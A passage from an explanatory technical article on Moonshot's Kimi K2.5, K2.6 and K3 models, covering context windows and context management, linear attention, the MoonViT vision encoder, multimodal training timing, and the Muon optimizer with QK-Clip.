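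After changing the angles, Moonshot trained the model further to use them. The *Kimi K2.5* report lists long documents, long videos and long chains of reasoning among the data for this stage. Training used 500 billion tokens, then 200 billion, as the length rose from 32,768 to 262,144. If the 200 billion were all at full length, K2.5 was trained on about 760,000 sequences of that length. The stage included far more long-text training than K2 had, but still made up under 5% of the tokens Moonshot added in making K2.5. The report states that the stage significantly improved the understanding of long texts and videos, but gives no before-and-after scores.

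Moonshot hasn't disclosed whether K2.6 had any long-context training beyond this. The window is the same size.

### What fills the window

A window of 262,144 tokens can hold a long novel, but an agent can fill it in one task. The files it opens, the web pages it loads and its own reasoning all take up space.

K2.6 inherits interleaved thinking, the pattern of alternating reasoning with tool calls, from K2 Thinking. The reasoning can be long. K2.5 generated an average of 25,000 tokens per problem on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and 36,000 on IMO-AnswerBench, a harder set. At 36,000 tokens each, seven problems would nearly fill the 256K-token window.

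K2.6 has an option, preserve_thinking, that keeps the reasoning from earlier turns in the context. In the model card's example, the model generates five random numbers in its reasoning and gives the user three of them. When the user asks for the other two, the model can give them only if that reasoning is still in the context. Moonshot says the option improves performance in coding agents, and used it when testing K2.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. However, keeping the reasoning fills the context window sooner.

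Some of K2.6's work is far too long for one context window. Moonshot describes a programming run with more than 4,000 tool calls, which would fit only if each call, with its result and accompanying reasoning, averaged under 66 tokens. The software running the model must have removed or summarised older material, or divided the work among several contexts.

Developers call this context management. On the K2.6 card, Moonshot lists a different rule for different tests:

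| Test | What it involves | When the context gets too long |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | Discard all earlier tool calls and results ("discard-all") |
| WideSearch | Collecting many facts into a table | Keep only the latest round of tool messages ("hide tool result") |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | Keep only the latest round of tool messages |
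| DeepSearchQA | Research questions with several steps | Count the task as failed |

Discard-all is cruder than hiding tool results because the agent returns to the question without its search history and may repeat searches that have already failed. Hiding older tool results lets the agent keep the latest evidence, though that evidence takes up some of the context window.

Even the crude discard-all method raised K2.5's BrowseComp score from 60.6 without context management to 74.9. Many of the failures evidently came from running out of context, although part of the gain may come from the fresh start, which lets a model that has used 200,000 tokens on a wrong idea try again. K2.6 scored 83.2 with discard-all, and Moonshot gives no figure without it. Agent swarms also relieve the shortage by giving each sub-agent its own context.

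### How much of the window is useful

The window size is the number of tokens the model accepts. Its useful length, the amount of text the model can search and reason about before accuracy drops, may be far shorter. Testers can measure this by asking similar questions with increasing amounts of surrounding text. No independent test of this kind appears to exist for K2.5 or K2.6.

K2.5 scored 61.0 on LongBench v2, a set of about 500 multiple-choice questions on long documents, according to Moonshot's technical report on the model. Moonshot also ran the benchmark itself on Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 68.2, Claude Opus 4.5 (64.4), DeepSeek-V3.2 (59.8) and GPT-5.2 (54.5). With 500 questions, the margin of sampling error is about four points either way, so K2.5 was roughly level with DeepSeek-V3.2 and not clearly behind Claude. The score is an average over documents of very different lengths, so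 it doesn't show the length at which accuracy starts to fall.

The benchmark table on K2.6's model card omits LongBench v2 and includes no test that measures accuracy at different context lengths. DeepSearchQA offers a little indirect evidence, since K2.6 answered 83.0% of its questions fully correctly with no context management. At least that share of the tasks therefore fit in the context window, though some may have used only a small part of it.

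Until someone runs a proper test, the 256K figure is best read as a limit on how many tokens K2.6 accepts. Users who depend on details from a 200,000-token document should check K2.6's answers against the document.

### How Kimi K3 reaches a million tokens

MLA shrinks the cache, but the cache and the attention computation for each new token still grow with the length of the context. At a million tokens, K2.6's design would need about 74 GB of cache for one conversation and at least 2.6 trillion attention operations for each new token. Moonshot replaced MLA in most of K3's layers.

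Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that Moonshot released in 2025. Of K3's 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) and 24 use a modified MLA. The pattern is three KDA layers followed by one MLA layer, with an extra MLA layer at the end.

A KDA head has no list of earlier tokens. It has a table *S* of 128 × 128 numbers and updates it with each new token, as SGLang's *Kimi K3* post explains. The head first fades the old contents, multiplying each row by its own factor *α* between 0 and 1. It then looks up what the table already holds for the new token's key *k*, and corrects the table towards the new value *v*:

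S ← Diag(α) S

r = Sᵀk

S ← S + β k (v − r)ᵀ

The model calculates the fading factors and the correction strength *β* from the current token. The head reads from the table by computing Sᵀq, the table's transpose multiplied by the query.

SGLang's example is a text in which a man is in Beijing and later moves to Shanghai. A table that only added new values would return a mixture of the two cities. KDA looks up the stored value, Beijing, and adds the difference between it and the new value, so Shanghai replaces Beijing when *β* is close to one.

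The tables take up about 54 MB per conversation on each of eight chips, however long the text is. Only the cache in the 24 MLA layers grows with the text, by 27 KB per token, compared with 70 KB for K2.6. A million tokens therefore need about 27 GB on each chip. Using MLA in all 93 layers would need 105 GB, according to SGLang.

Moonshot kept some MLA layers because a fixed-size table can't store everything. Each table has 128 rows, so it can hold at most 128 keys without interference between them, and a long text has far more. The MLA layers store every token separately, so they can retrieve details that have blurred in the tables.

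K3 also does not need YaRN. Its KDA layers carry information about order because older tokens have faded more times, and Moonshot removed the rotation from the MLA layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that nothing then needs rescaling when the context window grows.

The other change to MLA is a gate that scales each head's output. Softmax weights must add up to one, so when no token is relevant to a head, much of its weight often goes to the first token of the text. The gate can make that head's contribution very small. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which adding a gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. K2.6's published configuration has no setting for such a gate.

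Moonshot reports in its *Kimi K3* blog post that K3 scored 90.4 on BrowseComp with a million-token window and no context management. K2.5 scored far lower, at 60.6, also without context management, but K3 is much larger and more heavily trained, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of its attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* makes the related criticism that Moonshot supports the million-token claim with benchmark scores and hasn't published measurements of how attention behaves at that length.

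*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) provides some outside evidence for KDA itself. It describes another model with three KDA layers for each full-attention layer. In tests on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching to KDA from Gated DeltaNet, a similar method with a single fading factor per head, lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points. These results show that KDA is a good choice among fixed-memory methods, but the tests didn't compare it with full attention in every layer.

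The larger window also changed how Moonshot handles reasoning from earlier turns. Moonshot trained K3 with that reasoning always present and warns that K3's output may become highly unstable if the software leaves any out. Keeping the reasoning is optional in K2.6 but effectively required in K3, so K3 conversations use up context space faster.

According to Raschka, Moonshot's later K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 KDA layers but replaces the 24 remaining full-attention (MLA) layers with a gated form of DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In these layers, a learned component picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, and the layer ignores the rest. The unselected tokens stay available for later queries, so this reduces computation more than memory use. By contrast, when its context window is full, K2.6 compares each new token with all 262,144 positions in each of its 61 layers.

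## Image and video input, and what "native multimodal" means

Images and video share K2.6's 262,144-token context window with text. A vision encoder called MoonViT, a separate transformer much smaller than the language model, processes the images and video first. A projector then converts the encoder's output into lists of 7,168 numbers, the same length as the lists that represent words, and the language model processes both together.

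Moonshot AI's model card for K2.6 gives the encoder's name and its size, 400 million parameters, and shows how to send the model images and video. K2.6 inherits the details below from K2.5, whose technical report calls the encoder MoonViT-3D. Aquiles-ai's *MoonViT 3D*, a copy of the encoder extracted from K2.6's released weights, loads directly in the software for K2.5's encoder, so the two encoders have the same layout. Moonshot may still have trained the weights further.

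### One image, step by step

Suppose a user sends a screenshot 1,120 pixels wide and 840 pixels high. MoonViT-3D divides it into 80 × 60 = 4,800 square patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch is 588 numbers. A matrix turns these into a list of 1,152 numbers.

Many vision-language models (VLMs) first resize every image to one fixed square. For example, *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (Keh, Mercat and colleagues, 2025) uses an encoder that produces 729 tokens for any image. Resizing is fine for a photo of a dog but can make the small print in a screenshot unreadable. Another approach is to cut a large image into pieces and encode each one separately. MoonViT instead encodes the whole image at its original resolution, so a larger image has more patches. Moonshot first used MoonViT in a small model from 2025, and the *Kimi-VL Technical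 Report* (2025) credits it with that model's results on very detailed images.

The encoder also adds a position vector to each patch to mark where it sits in the image. These vectors come from a learned 64 × 64 grid, which fits an image of 896 × 896 pixels. For images of other dimensions, the software resizes the grid by interpolating between neighbouring entries, as described in Kornia, an open-source vision library, for its copy of the Kimi-VL encoder.

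The software then lays the patches end to end in one sequence. Larger images produce longer sequences, but chips work most efficiently on uniform blocks. MoonViT therefore uses NaViT packing, which joins the patches of several images into one long sequence in which each patch attends only to patches from the same image. This lets Moonshot train on a phone screenshot and a scanned poster in the same batch without resizing either.

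The sequence passes through 27 transformer layers. Every patch can draw on every other patch of its image, whereas a token in the language model can draw only on earlier tokens. The encoder's layout, with 16 attention heads and feed-forward networks 4,304 numbers wide, comes from an older Google model. Those dimensions give 416.9 million parameters, which Moonshot rounds to 400 million. Adding the Kimi-VL projector brings the count to 447,545,840, which exactly matches the number Kornia lists for its copy.

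After the last layer, MoonViT-3D joins each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring patches into a single list *z* of 4 × 1,152 = 4,608 numbers. The 4,800 patches become 1,200 lists. The projector then applies two matrices with a nonlinear function, GELU, between them:

v = W₂ GELU(W₁ z)

According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5 vision*, W₁ keeps the length at 4,608 and W₂ changes it to 7,168. The prompt contains placeholder tokens where the image belongs, and the software replaces them with the projector's output. The language model then processes the 1,200 lists like any other tokens.

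Each image token covers 28 × 28 pixels, and about 218 screenshots of this size would fill the context window. K2.6 outputs only text, so it can't produce an image except by writing code that draws one.

### Four video frames at a time

A video is a series of images, and encoding each frame separately would fill the window quickly. MoonViT-3D takes up to four consecutive frames at once. It puts the patches of all four into one sequence, so that attention connects patches across time as well as space. After the last layer, it averages the four lists at each position in the frame:

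pooled = (frame 1 + frame 2 + frame 3 + frame 4) / 4

The 2 × 2 merge and the projector then work as they do for a still image. Four frames therefore take up as many tokens as one, so four times as much footage fits in the context window.

The frames exchange information in 27 layers of attention before they are averaged, so the list for a patch can encode that something is moving left. Averaging the raw pixels would produce a blur. The *Kimi K2.5* report credits this attention across time with better understanding of fast motion, but doesn't compare the encoder with and without it. Averaging must still lose some information, since a caption that appears in only one of the four frames contributes only a quarter of the average.

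The encoder uses the same weights for images and video, treating an image as a group with one frame. Moonshot chose this design so that what it learned from still images, which are more plentiful, would carry over to video.

Moonshot's test settings for K2.5 show how much the compression matters. For long videos, it sampled 2,048 frames at a resolution of 448 pixels. If the frames were square, each would need 256 tokens:

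2,048 frames / 4 × 256 tokens = 131,072 tokens

The averaged frames take up exactly half the context window. Without averaging, they would need 524,288 tokens, twice the model's limit. Even widescreen frames of 448 × 252 pixels would exceed the limit without averaging, at about 295,000 tokens.

The frames in these tests are evenly spaced, so in an hour-long video they are about 1.8 seconds apart and a group of four spans more than five seconds. Anything that appears and disappears between two frames never reaches the model. For short clips, Moonshot used fewer but more detailed frames, 128 at up to 896 pixels.

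At release, K2.6 accepted video only through Moonshot's official API. The model card describes video chat as experimental and says this limit applies "for now". The downloadable weights contained the whole encoder, including the part that handles time, but Moonshot didn't support video on vLLM or SGLang. The card's benchmark table has no video tests, although the K2.5 report had six.

### How Moonshot trained the encoder

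Moonshot started MoonViT-3D from SigLIP-SO-400M, an image encoder that Google had trained with a contrastive loss. That kind of training uses pairs of images and captions. One network turns the image into a list *x*, and another turns the caption into a list *y*. SigLIP's loss for a pair is

loss = −log sigmoid(m (t x · y + b))

where *m* is 1 if the caption belongs to the image and −1 if it doesn't, and *t* and *b* are learned numbers. Training pulls the lists of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

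Moonshot then trained the encoder further with a caption loss alone. A language model receives the encoded image and has to predict the accompanying text, word by word:

loss = −[log P(w₁ | image) + log P(w₂ | image, w₁) + …]

Kimi-VL's encoder had been trained with both losses, and Moonshot does not explain why it dropped the contrastive one. A plausible reason is that a model can often match an image to its caption from the gist alone, but has to pick up the details to predict every word on a photographed receipt. The text in this stage included alt text from the web, synthetic captions for images and video, text visible in images, and the coordinates of boxes around objects.

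For most of this stage, Moonshot used its own Moonlight-16B-A3B, rather than K2, as the language model that made the predictions. Moonlight activates about 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters per token, roughly a tenth as many as K2 activates. The stage used about a trillion tokens, and Moonshot adjusted only the encoder. Using the smaller model reduced the computation needed, because adjusting the encoder requires running the language model forwards and backwards on every example.

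Moonshot could not then connect the encoder directly to K2, because Kimi-VL's projector produces lists of 2,048 numbers and K2 needs lists of 7,168. It therefore ran a second, very short stage with K2 in place, training only the projector. Without this stage, K2 would have received input close to noise at the start of joint training.

In joint training, Moonshot adjusted both the vision encoder and the language model. Developers usually split a large model's layers over many chips and put the vision encoder on the same chips as the first layers. The workload on those chips then varies, because one batch may contain three small images and the next forty large ones. To avoid this, Moonshot put a full copy of the encoder on every chip and divided the images evenly. In each training step, the chips first encode all the images, then train the language model as they would on text, and finally run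 the encoder again to adjust it. Moonshot reports that this made multimodal training 90% as efficient as training on text alone.

### What "native multimodal" means

Moonshot calls K2.5, K2.6 and K3 "native multimodal" models. "Multimodal" means a model handles more than one kind of input. "Native" has no agreed definition, but it always contrasts with adding vision to a finished text model.

The add-on method is older and cheaper. The developer attaches an image encoder to a language model that has finished pre-training, then trains the combination on a comparatively small amount of image data. Keh and colleagues list nine models made roughly this way, including Flamingo, PaliGemma and Qwen-VL. Some developers adjust only the projector and leave the language model unchanged.

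*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) gives the strictest definition of "native", which covers only models that train on images and text from the first step. Moonshot uses the term more loosely in the K2.5 report, to mean large-scale joint pre-training on mixed text and images rather than a short vision stage at the end.

The related term "early fusion" is also ambiguous. Moonshot uses it to mean that images enter the training data early. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) uses it for an architecture in which image patches go straight into the language model without a separate encoder. By the paper's definition, every Kimi model with vision is a late-fusion model.

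### Moonshot's experiment on timing

Moonshot bases its case for early fusion on one experiment in the K2.5 report. It trained three models on the same total amounts of text and image data but introduced the images at different points. The first model trained on images from the start, the second from halfway, and the third in the last fifth of training. Because the totals were fixed, introducing images later meant that they made up a larger share of the remaining training data.

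| | Early | Mid | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images introduced after | 0% of training | 50% | 80% |
| Vision share of tokens from then on | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Vision knowledge | 25.8 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| Vision reasoning | 43.8 | 40.7 | 39.0 |
| Reading text in images (OCR) | 65.7 | 64.1 | 61.5 |
| Text knowledge | 45.5 | 43.9 | 43.1 |
| Text reasoning | 58.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |
| Code | 24.8 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

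The budgets do match. Half of training at 20% and a fifth of training at 50% both come to 10% of all tokens.

The early model beat the late one on all six measures. The gaps were 4.8 points in vision reasoning, 4.2 in OCR, 2.4 in text knowledge, 1.6 in vision knowledge, and under one point each in code and text reasoning. The early and mid models differed by more than two points only in vision reasoning, and the mid model was slightly ahead in text reasoning.

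The table has no error bars, so it is hard to tell which of these gaps are real. The report also leaves out the model sizes, the number of training tokens, the names of the tests and whether Moonshot trained each model more than once. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score of around 40% has a sampling error of about three points either way. If the tests were that size, the gaps in vision reasoning and OCR between early and late would probably hold up, but gaps of under one point would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

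Two models trained on the same recipe with different random starting values also end up with slightly different scores, and testing on more questions would not remove this second kind of error. All six rows of the table come from the same three models, so if the early run happened to go well, most of its scores would be higher. The consistent direction of the results is therefore weaker evidence than the same pattern across six separate experiments would be.

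The design also changes the vision ratio along with the point at which image training starts. Half of the late model's remaining tokens went to images, so the table can't separate the effects of timing and ratio. Moonshot nevertheless concludes that the vision ratio has "minimal impact on final multimodal performance". Supporting that would require comparing models with the same starting point and different ratios, which a fixed budget doesn't allow.

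The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment, may also have played a part. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. If Moonshot did so here, the late model had to learn about images while its parameters were changing very little. The report doesn't describe the learning rate schedule.

In the mid and late models, text performance fell when images were introduced and then gradually recovered, a pattern Moonshot calls "dip-and-recover". The early model had no such dip. Moonshot attributes the dip to the sudden arrival of unfamiliar tokens, which disrupts what the model has learned about language. The learning curves have no numbers on their axes, so readers can't tell how deep the dips were. The late model also had only a fifth of its training left to recover, and might have caught up further with more training.

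### What other experiments found

Liew and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Moonshot's. They also fixed the amounts of text and image data, at 56 billion tokens in total, and varied when they introduced the images. In their one-billion-parameter model, delaying images until about 40% of the way through training lowered the score on HellaSwag, a text test, from 48.6% to 45.7%. This agrees with Moonshot's result for text.

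Liew and colleagues' results for vision differ from Moonshot's. Moonshot found its largest gaps in vision, where the early model was clearly ahead. In Liew and colleagues' comparison, the delayed model was better at predicting captions. On tests of visual question answering, its scores differed from the early model's by less than half a point on MME and GQA, and it did somewhat better on DocVQA. Liew and colleagues still recommend early fusion, because late fusion weakens language ability and its advantage in caption prediction shrinks as models grow. Their largest model in this comparison had about a thousandth of K2.5's parameters.

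Two other studies reach opposite conclusions about timing, but neither held the data fixed as Moonshot did. Keh and colleagues took a 1.4-billion-parameter model at various points in its text training and trained each version on 28 billion more tokens, a tenth of them image captions. The version that started 80% of the way through text training did best. It would probably have beaten the 20% version anyway, because it had trained on four times as much text. Their more useful finding is that it also beat the fully trained version, for which they had to raise the learning rate again.

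*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that introducing images earlier in training improves most visual abilities, while the benefit to language of delaying them levels off. Every model in that experiment trained on a trillion tokens in total, and half the tokens were visual from the point where images were introduced. A model that started on images immediately therefore trained on 500 billion visual tokens, while one that started after 800 billion tokens trained on only 100 billion. The extra visual data alone would probably make the first model better at vision.

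Together, these studies moderately support the claim that early fusion protects language ability. The evidence that it improves vision under a fixed budget comes mainly from Moonshot's own table.

### Does K2.5 pass its own test?

Moonshot didn't build K2.5 the way the winning model in its experiment was built. Joint training began from what the K2.5 report calls a "near-end" checkpoint of K2, a saved version from close to the end of K2's pre-training. The K2.5 card on Hugging Face, also titled *Kimi K2.5*, names the finished K2 base model as the starting point instead. Either way, the language model had already trained on about 15.5 trillion tokens of pure text, the figure Bai and colleagues give for K2. It then trained on 15 trillion mixed tokens and a further 0.7 trillion in the long-context stage:

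15.5 / (15.5 + 15 + 0.7) ≈ 50%

Images came in about halfway through the model's whole training history, which corresponds to the "mid" column of Moonshot's table. "Mid" scored below "early" on five of the six measures. The report's introduction says K2.5 mixes text and vision "with a constant ratio throughout the entire training process", which can only be true of the training that Moonshot added to K2. The report doesn't give the ratio.

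By the strict definition, K2.5 isn't a native multimodal model, and neither is K2.6 if Moonshot built it from K2.5. Moonshot probably built on its existing trillion-parameter text model because that model had been expensive to train, and starting again would have roughly doubled the cost of K2.5. The table suggests that the loss in quality was small.

The claim holds in a weaker sense. K2.5 trained on mixed data for about as long as it had trained on text, and Moonshot updated every part of the model throughout, whereas Keh and colleagues' image stage added less than 1% to the tokens their model had already processed. Joint training on K2.5's scale leaves plenty of time to recover from a dip in performance, and keeping text in the mix gave the language model less opportunity to forget what it knew. Moonshot also credits joint pre-training with making text-only fine-tuning enough to get K2.5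 using tools on images, a result covered in the post-training section.

Starting from a checkpoint near the end of K2's training may also have helped. If K2's learning rate had not yet fallen to its lowest point, Moonshot could have continued training without raising it much, which Keh and colleagues found works best. Moonshot gives no reason for the choice, so this is a guess.

The K2.6 model card describes the model as "native multimodal" but gives no training details to support the label. The term most likely refers to K2.5's joint training, and Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many images K2.6 trained on after that.

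### Kimi K3's encoder

For K3, Moonshot stopped using SigLIP. It trained a new encoder, MoonViT-V2, from random weights using only the language model's next-token prediction objective, with no contrastive training and no separate stage to align the encoder with the language model.

K3's image encoder resembles its predecessor in size and purpose. The *Kimi K3* model card gives it 401 million parameters. AI4Industry's *MoonViT-V2*, a copy of the encoder taken from K3's weights, lists the same 27 layers, 14 × 14 patches, 2 × 2 merge and averaging over frames. The encoder's internal vectors are shorter, at 1,024 numbers, and it has 12 attention heads instead of 16. An image can measure up to about 3,584 × 3,584 pixels, or about 16,400 tokens. Video no longer carries the experimental warning, and the K3 card reports scores on two video tests, although its specification table lists only text and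 images as inputs.

Moonshot made the change for stability. It compared the new encoder, MoonViT-V2, with a MoonViT-3D that started from SigLIP. According to study notes on the *Kimi K3* report, the SigLIP version needed persistently larger adjustments during joint training, with frequent sudden spikes, which can damage a model or force the developer to restart from an earlier checkpoint. MoonViT-V2 trained more smoothly and matched the older encoder on vision tests. Moonshot had also started K2.5's encoder from SigLIP, and K2.6's encoder presumably descends from it.

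Training a visual encoder from random weights probably works only with a great deal of data. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) describes an attempt to train an encoder with SigLIP's layout from scratch alongside a much smaller language model. This tripled the run's computation. After 6 billion tokens, the encoder contributed almost nothing to reading text in images or understanding screen layouts, and the run ended at 8.1 billion. K2.5's joint training used more than 1,800 times as many tokens. A developer with a small budget still has good reason to start from a pretrained SigLIP encoder.

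K3 also fits the word "native" better than K2.5, because Moonshot trained K3's encoder together with the language model. If Moonshot included images in training from the first step, K3 meets even Liew and colleagues' strict definition.

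## Pre-training: the optimizer, the data and the stages

Moonshot has published nothing about the pre-training of K2.6. This section draws on its reports on K2, which it trained on text in 2025, and on K2.5, which it made by training K2 further on text, images and video.

Moonshot's main concern with K2 was token efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from each token. Bai and colleagues argue that high-quality human text is getting scarce, so developers have to get more out of the text they have. To do this, Moonshot used an optimizer called Muon and rewrote some of its best text so that K2 could train on several versions of it.

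### What an optimizer does

For each batch of text, the training software calculates the loss and then the gradient, which has one number for every parameter. That number is the rate at which the loss would rise if the parameter increased slightly. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. The simplest one moves each parameter a little way against its gradient:

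W ← W − ηG

Here W is a matrix of weights, G is its gradient and η is the learning rate, or step size.

This rule works badly for large models because some parameters have far larger gradients than others, and no single step size suits them all. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient (*m*) and squared gradient (*v*). It moves the parameter in proportion to *m*/√*v*, so parameters with small but steady gradients move about as far as those with large ones. It also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay.

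AdamW treats each entry of a matrix separately, while Muon treats the matrix as a whole. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its input in different directions. In a typical Adam update, a few large singular values dominate, so most of the change goes into a few directions. *ArchSpace* (2026), describing its own training recipe, explains that Muon keeps the directions but brings all the singular values close to one.

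A 2 × 2 gradient with rows (5.1, 4.9) and (4.9, 5.1) has singular values of 10 and 0.2. If the gradient has been steady, AdamW divides each entry by its usual size and gets rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), whose singular values are 2 and 0, so the update loses the weaker direction. Muon sets both singular values to one and gets rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the weights change equally in both directions.

K2's version of Muon has three steps for a matrix with n rows and m columns:

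M ← μM + G

O = NewtonSchulz(M) × 0.2 √max(n, m)

W ← W − η(O + λW)

The first step adds the new gradient to the momentum, a decaying sum of earlier gradients. The second evens out the momentum's singular values, and the third updates the weights and applies weight decay with strength λ.

Calculating singular values exactly is slow for large matrices, so Muon uses the Newton–Schulz method, which needs only matrix multiplications. The simplest form of the method scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds one, then repeatedly replaces each singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. *ArchSpace* uses five rounds of a variant with a fifth-degree polynomial.

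The factor 0.2 √max(n, m) corrects for the shape of the matrix. Evening out the singular values leaves update entries with a typical size of 1/√max(n, m), so large matrices would otherwise change too slowly. The factor brings the typical entry to 0.2 for any shape, which is about the same as in an AdamW update, so developers can reuse learning rates that worked with AdamW.

Muon also uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running value per parameter instead of two. For a trillion parameters at four bytes per value, this saves about 4 TB.

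Moonshot first tested this version on Moonlight, its 16-billion-parameter model. Bai and colleagues report that Muon substantially outperformed AdamW there with the same model size, data and computation. Other developers have since adopted Muon, with exceptions for some parts of the model. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports keeping AdamW for the input and output vocabulary tables and finding that Muon made the expert router unstable early in training. The algorithm in the K2 report lists no exceptions.

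### Attention scores above 1,000

Attention scores grew too large when Moonshot used Muon on larger models. In a mixture-of-experts model with 9 billion active parameters and 53 billion in total, the highest scores, measured before softmax, soon passed 1,000. Bai and colleagues say that scores this high usually make training unstable, with large jumps in the loss and sometimes complete failure. Su Jianlin (苏剑林, 2025) writes in *QK-Clip* that the problem appeared later, when Moonshot tried to go beyond 100 billion parameters.

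High scores are a problem because softmax depends on the differences between them. If the two best-matching tokens score 1,000 and 980, the second gets about two billionths of the first one's attention weight. The head then attends almost entirely to one token and gets almost no gradient to correct this. A small change in the model's weights can also switch it abruptly to a different token.

A model can still work well with a few very high scores. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a widely used open model. Between 26 and 28 of the model's heads had scores above 100. The paper identifies them as "attention sinks", heads that put most of their weight on a token with little relevant content. Their scores stayed stable during further training, whereas those in Moonshot's test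 model kept rising.

Bai and colleagues offer a hypothesis about why Muon is more prone to this than AdamW. A score can't exceed a limit set by the lengths of the two token lists and the largest singular values of the query and key matrices:

|q · k| ≤ ‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖ ‖W_q‖ ‖W_k‖

The model rescales the token vectors before attention, so their lengths stay bounded and only the query and key matrices can drive the growth in attention scores. Muon's updates are equally large in every direction, which makes them more likely to partly line up with a direction in which a matrix is already large. The score depends on the product of the two matrices, so if the largest singular value of each rises tenfold, the upper limit on the score rises a hundredfold.

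Moonshot supports the first part of this explanation with a result from Moonlight, where weights trained with Muon had more evenly spread singular values than weights trained with AdamW. The report does not describe any experiment that tests whether the updates line up as the hypothesis requires.

### QK-Clip

Two common remedies already existed, but neither suited K2. Soft-capping squeezes the scores into a fixed range after the head computes them, but the queries and keys can keep growing. Query-key normalization (QK-Norm) rescales every query and key to a standard length before comparing them, which prevents this growth.

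QK-Norm doesn't fit multi-head latent attention (MLA) because it rescales each key using the key's length. Calculating that length requires the full key, which MLA avoids computing when K2 generates text. Storing the lengths might get around this, but it would add 64 numbers per token in each layer, one for each head, to the 576 that MLA already stores. Bai and colleagues don't discuss that option.

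Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. For each head, the software records the highest score in the current batch:

S = max (q · k) / √d

If S is above a threshold τ, it calculates

γ = τ / S

and shrinks the head's weights after Muon has updated them. In MLA, each score is the sum of a content part and a position part, so there are separate rules for the matrices behind each:

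W_qc ← √γ W_qc  (query, content part)

W_kc ← √γ W_kc  (key, content part)

W_qr ← γ W_qr  (query, rotary part, which encodes position)

Suppose a head's highest score is 400 and the threshold is 100. Then γ is 0.25 and √γ is 0.5, so the software halves the head's content weights for both queries and keys and cuts its rotary query weights to a quarter. If 300 of the 400 came from content and 100 from position, the new score is

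300 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.25 = 75 + 25 = 100

The software leaves the rotary key unchanged because all 64 heads in the layer share it, and shrinking it to correct one head would change the other 63. It instead applies the whole reduction to that head's rotary query weights.

Every score in the head falls to a quarter of its previous value, so the tokens keep their order but their weights become more even. Two tokens whose scores were 20 points apart are now 5 apart, and the lower-scoring one gets about 0.7% of the other's weight, up from two billionths.

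QK-Clip gives each head its own γ because Moonshot found that only a few heads had exploding scores. In the simplest version, all heads would share one γ based on the highest score in any head, so one head with a maximum of 400 would reduce a healthy head's maximum from 30 to 7.5.

QK-Clip shrinks weights, which could interfere with learning, so Moonshot trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one with QK-Clip and one without. It set the threshold at 30 to make clipping more aggressive than in K2. The two loss curves were nearly the same, and Moonshot found no statistically significant drop in performance on other tests.

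Moonshot calls the combination of Muon, weight decay, the shape correction and QK-Clip "MuonClip". Other developers have also adopted QK-Clip. *Motif 3* (2026) describes checking the scores every 10 steps, with a threshold of 100 in the main run and 200 when training on 256K-token sequences. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* found QK-Clip unnecessary for fine-tuning Qwen2.5, where the scores weren't growing, and harmful when combined with its own version of Muon. QK-Clip seems most useful in long pre-training runs.

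### The K2 run

K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike (a sudden jump in the loss). Bai and colleagues plot the unsmoothed loss at every step, leaving out only the very beginning, so any large spike should be visible.

The highest attention scores rose quickly to the threshold of 100 and stayed there for a while. In the first 70,000 steps, QK-Clip acted at least once on 12.7% of the heads, or about 500 of 3,904. After that, all scores were below 100, so QK-Clip was no longer triggered. The whole run took about 231,000 steps at 67 million tokens per step, so the scores settled after roughly 30% of training.

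Moonshot didn't train the full K2 model without QK-Clip, so nobody knows whether such a run would have failed. Judging by the test model, it would likely have had problems.

Moonshot raised the learning rate to 0.0002 over the first 500 steps, held it there for 10 trillion tokens, and then lowered it to 0.00002 over the remaining 5.5 trillion. It lowered the rate again to 0.000007 in a final phase of 460 billion tokens, apparently in addition to the 15.5 trillion.

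Moonshot hasn't said which checkpoint K2.5 started from. If it was one saved just before the final phase, the learning rate was still about three times its eventual minimum.

Moonshot changed the optimizer and the schedule for K3. Its *Kimi K3* blog post describes Per-Head Muon, which evens out the singular values for each attention head separately. Standard Muon does this for the whole query matrix at once, although heads can need quite different updates. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the per-head version worked better in DeepSeek's tests too, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* found that it improved loss and benchmark scores.

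Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that lowering the learning rate along a cosine curve consistently beat K2's method of holding it constant and then lowering it. Moonshot tuned the other settings separately for each schedule, because the same settings can favor one over the other. K2 might therefore have done slightly better with a cosine schedule, though Moonshot made the comparison while developing K3.

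### Text data and rephrasing

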